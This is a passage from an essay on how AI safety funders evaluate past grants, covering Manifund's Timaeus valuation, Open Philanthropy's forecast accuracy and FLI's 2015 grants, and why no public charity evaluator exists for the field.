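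For the value, Manifund used Timaeus. Its grantmakers gave the project $143,000 in August 2023, the first funding it received. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, the new alignment organization to which Coefficient Giving had granted $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it were a start-up company and its donors as investors:

Timaeus's share of the Resolution grant: 20% × $160 million = $32 million

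growth since 2023: $32 million / $599,700 raised that year ≈ 53

value of Manifund's stake: $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

This exceeds the $5.2 million that Manifund says it has spent on the whole program. Manifund calls the 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But at 10%, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, less than the program cost.

The calculation also leaves out dilution, the reduction in early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same percentage of itself every year. If that was 20%, fundraising in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the 2023 donors' stake to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original size. The return would then be about 27-fold, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million.

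A more basic problem is that the $32 million is money going into research, not a result of it. A company's later investors pay for a claim on future profits and lose money if they are wrong. Coefficient bought no such claim, and the figure would be just as high if its grant turned out to be a mistake. Later funding is also not an independent check on earlier funding. If each funder takes confidence from the one before, an early error can attract a lot of money. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, believes that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning the next grants.

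Manifund's earlier claim was more modest. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, and credited Manifund with helping Timaeus start several months sooner. Richardson also pointed to the papers Timaeus and its collaborators had published. Those papers, and the benefit of having them months earlier, are better evidence of the grant's value than the size of a later donation.

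Measuring success by later funding also favors independent groups. A nonprofit can grow or merge and raise a very large sum, but a scholar has no equivalent. One Astral Codex Ten grant helped an anonymous researcher interview for a professorship. The researcher got the job and now leads AI safety research at a university. That may be an excellent result for a small grant, but Manifund's formula doesn't count it.

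Reviewing only the best grants leaves out what a funder could learn from the rest. The six successes received about $740,000, while Manifund lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. Manifund lets readers browse all of them, and it also published a ranking by an AI model and included the top five among its six successes. But the appeal doesn't discuss what became of the other 85% of the money.

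Richardson's review did include three grants that had been poor fits for the program. One was $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might speed up AI development. If it did, the grant could do more harm than good, and one success elsewhere would no longer guarantee that the program did good overall. Another was $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks directed to a publication run by his own organization. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark would have been a fairer example. His point about the timing was reasonable, and Manifund deserves credit for printing the objection.

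### Why small samples mislead

Even an honest search for hits can't reveal much about a funder with few grants. Suppose each of a fund's grants has a 5% chance of being a hit. The chance that 23 grants include none is 0.95²³, or 31%. A fund twice as good, with a 10% chance per grant, would still have no hits 9% of the time.

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds on which of these two funds made the grants. Finding no hits should raise the probability that it was the weaker fund to 78%. Finding at least one should raise the probability that it was the better fund to only 57%, because the weaker fund would also have at least one hit 69% of the time. A single famous success is therefore a poor reason to choose one funder over another. If each fund made 820 grants, as many as the LTFF did, they would have about 41 and 82 hits, and chance would be very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

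A random sample of 60 of those 820 grants would include only about three of the 41 hits. A better plan is to look briefly at every grant for signs of great success or serious harm, then examine a random sample thoroughly to find out how the ordinary grants went.

### How well grantmakers predict results

Since hits are rare, a funder also needs feedback on more common events, such as whether a grantee hires the staff it planned to. Open Philanthropy asked its grantmakers to predict such events in their write-ups. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) counted 2,850 predictions across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. By March 2022, staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

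Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.250. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, a modest improvement.

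Prieto's slides from the same month, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into parts. Poor calibration added only 0.004 to the score, as events forecast at about 60% happened roughly 60% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half came true, though there were just eight. The forecasts were weaker on resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Resolution improved the score by 0.037, while perfect foresight would have improved it by 0.250. This may be because grantmakers typically spent seconds or minutes on each forecast.

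The figures may make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Another 602 predictions had come due but had not been scored true or false, many of them about grants that were still active. Prieto explains that outsiders would struggle to score the predictions because they are very detailed, some of the information is confidential, and demanding questions could damage relations with grantees. A funder could reduce these problems by having one trusted outsider rescore a random sample of 50 predictions.

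Prieto also points out that good forecasts don't guarantee good grants, since an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. The Brier score is particularly uninformative about hits. If 5% of grants are hits, someone who correctly gives each grant a 5% chance will score 0.0475, barely better than the 0.0500 scored by someone who believes hits are impossible. Predictions are more useful if they concern the quality of the work. One Open Philanthropy grantmaker, for example, gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

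### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Open Philanthropy also reviewed an early set of AI safety grants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a competition for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the 37 winning projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and that grantees had organized or attended 87 workshops.

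Dividing Open Philanthropy's contribution by 43 papers gives about $28,000 per paper, but the competition would have gone ahead without that money. The contribution probably paid for about eight projects that would otherwise not have been funded. Six of these had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. If the eight published at the average rate, they produced about nine papers, at roughly $130,000 each. This estimate is also uncertain, because FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving the other projects less.

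The staff considered four of the 37 projects especially likely to help the field grow. They would have considered funding nine others themselves. Another eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. The staff had low confidence in these judgments because they hadn't studied the projects in depth. They also weren't independent, since one had helped FLI run the competition. Many of the projects were only halfway through a three-year term.

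The review was still useful because it recorded that Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that mention safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. That risk is greatest with established academics, and a count of papers wouldn't reveal it. Few reviews count the funder's own time, but this one did. One staff member thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the considerable time he had spent on it.

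### Why AI safety has no public charity evaluator

Small donors can't run reviews like these. In global health they can rely on GiveWell, which publishes detailed cost-effectiveness estimates for charities. *Is there an AI safety GiveWell*, a discussion from September 2025, gave several reasons why AI safety has no equivalent.

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, argued that nobody could estimate a donation's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigor. Readers would disagree about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens still thought people should make more of these estimates. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested estimating a grant's effect separately under each of several worldviews. That would at least stop two donors from arguing about a grant when their disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

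Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before joining Open Philanthropy, stressed how quickly the field changes. A research topic can fall out of fashion within a few years, while one study that GiveWell used took about eight years to complete. This is a strong objection to ranking today's charities, but a weaker one to reviewing old grants, because what a grant achieved in 2023 won't change. Zabel also doubted that there were enough small and medium-sized donors to justify the work. If many AI company employees start giving, there may be enough.

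Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, emphasized incentives. He said that the field is small enough for opinions to spread by word of mouth, that criticizing people one knows takes a thick skin, and that large funders gain little by publishing their analyses because they will have money either way. A comment from a Longview employee in the same discussion supports this explanation. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates and offers its advice to donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, so at least some of the analysis exists but most donors never see it.

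Several people have tried to fill the gap. *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, by Kniejski, proposed comparing organizations for as little as $500, using citations to judge research. Kniejski gave up after concluding that nobody knew how to evaluate technical research. An attempt at Manifund to estimate the cost-effectiveness of safety organizations ended without a model. Manifund's *Announcing Manival* then introduced a tool that assesses proposals rather than results. Its AI models search the web, score a proposal on points such as the leaders' expertise, and write an overall evaluation. By April 2026 Chen had co-written a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety and had no others planned. Videos have view counts and known budgets, so they are much easier to compare than the research of Redwood and CHAI.

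A newer project, grantmaking.ai, might eventually make retrospective reviews easier. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes it as a public database of organizations and researchers seeking money, with reviews by experienced grantmakers. Its founders planned to test it with $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and to publish every application, review and decision. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), decisions were due by July 28. If the reviewers stated clearly what they expected, anyone could compare those expectations with the results in 2028, for both rejected and funded projects.

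For now, donors have less guidance than they did a year ago. The two funds that Giving What We Can relied on for advice about catastrophic risks, the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that the organization approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. The organization plans more evaluations in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the organization's favorable view of the LTFF doesn't carry over, because the new fund has a different team.

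The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that include assessments of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to justify the rest. A few months of grants won't be nearly enough to show whether the fund can identify the few that succeed, but the first report could show whether its staff are writing down what they expect from their grants.
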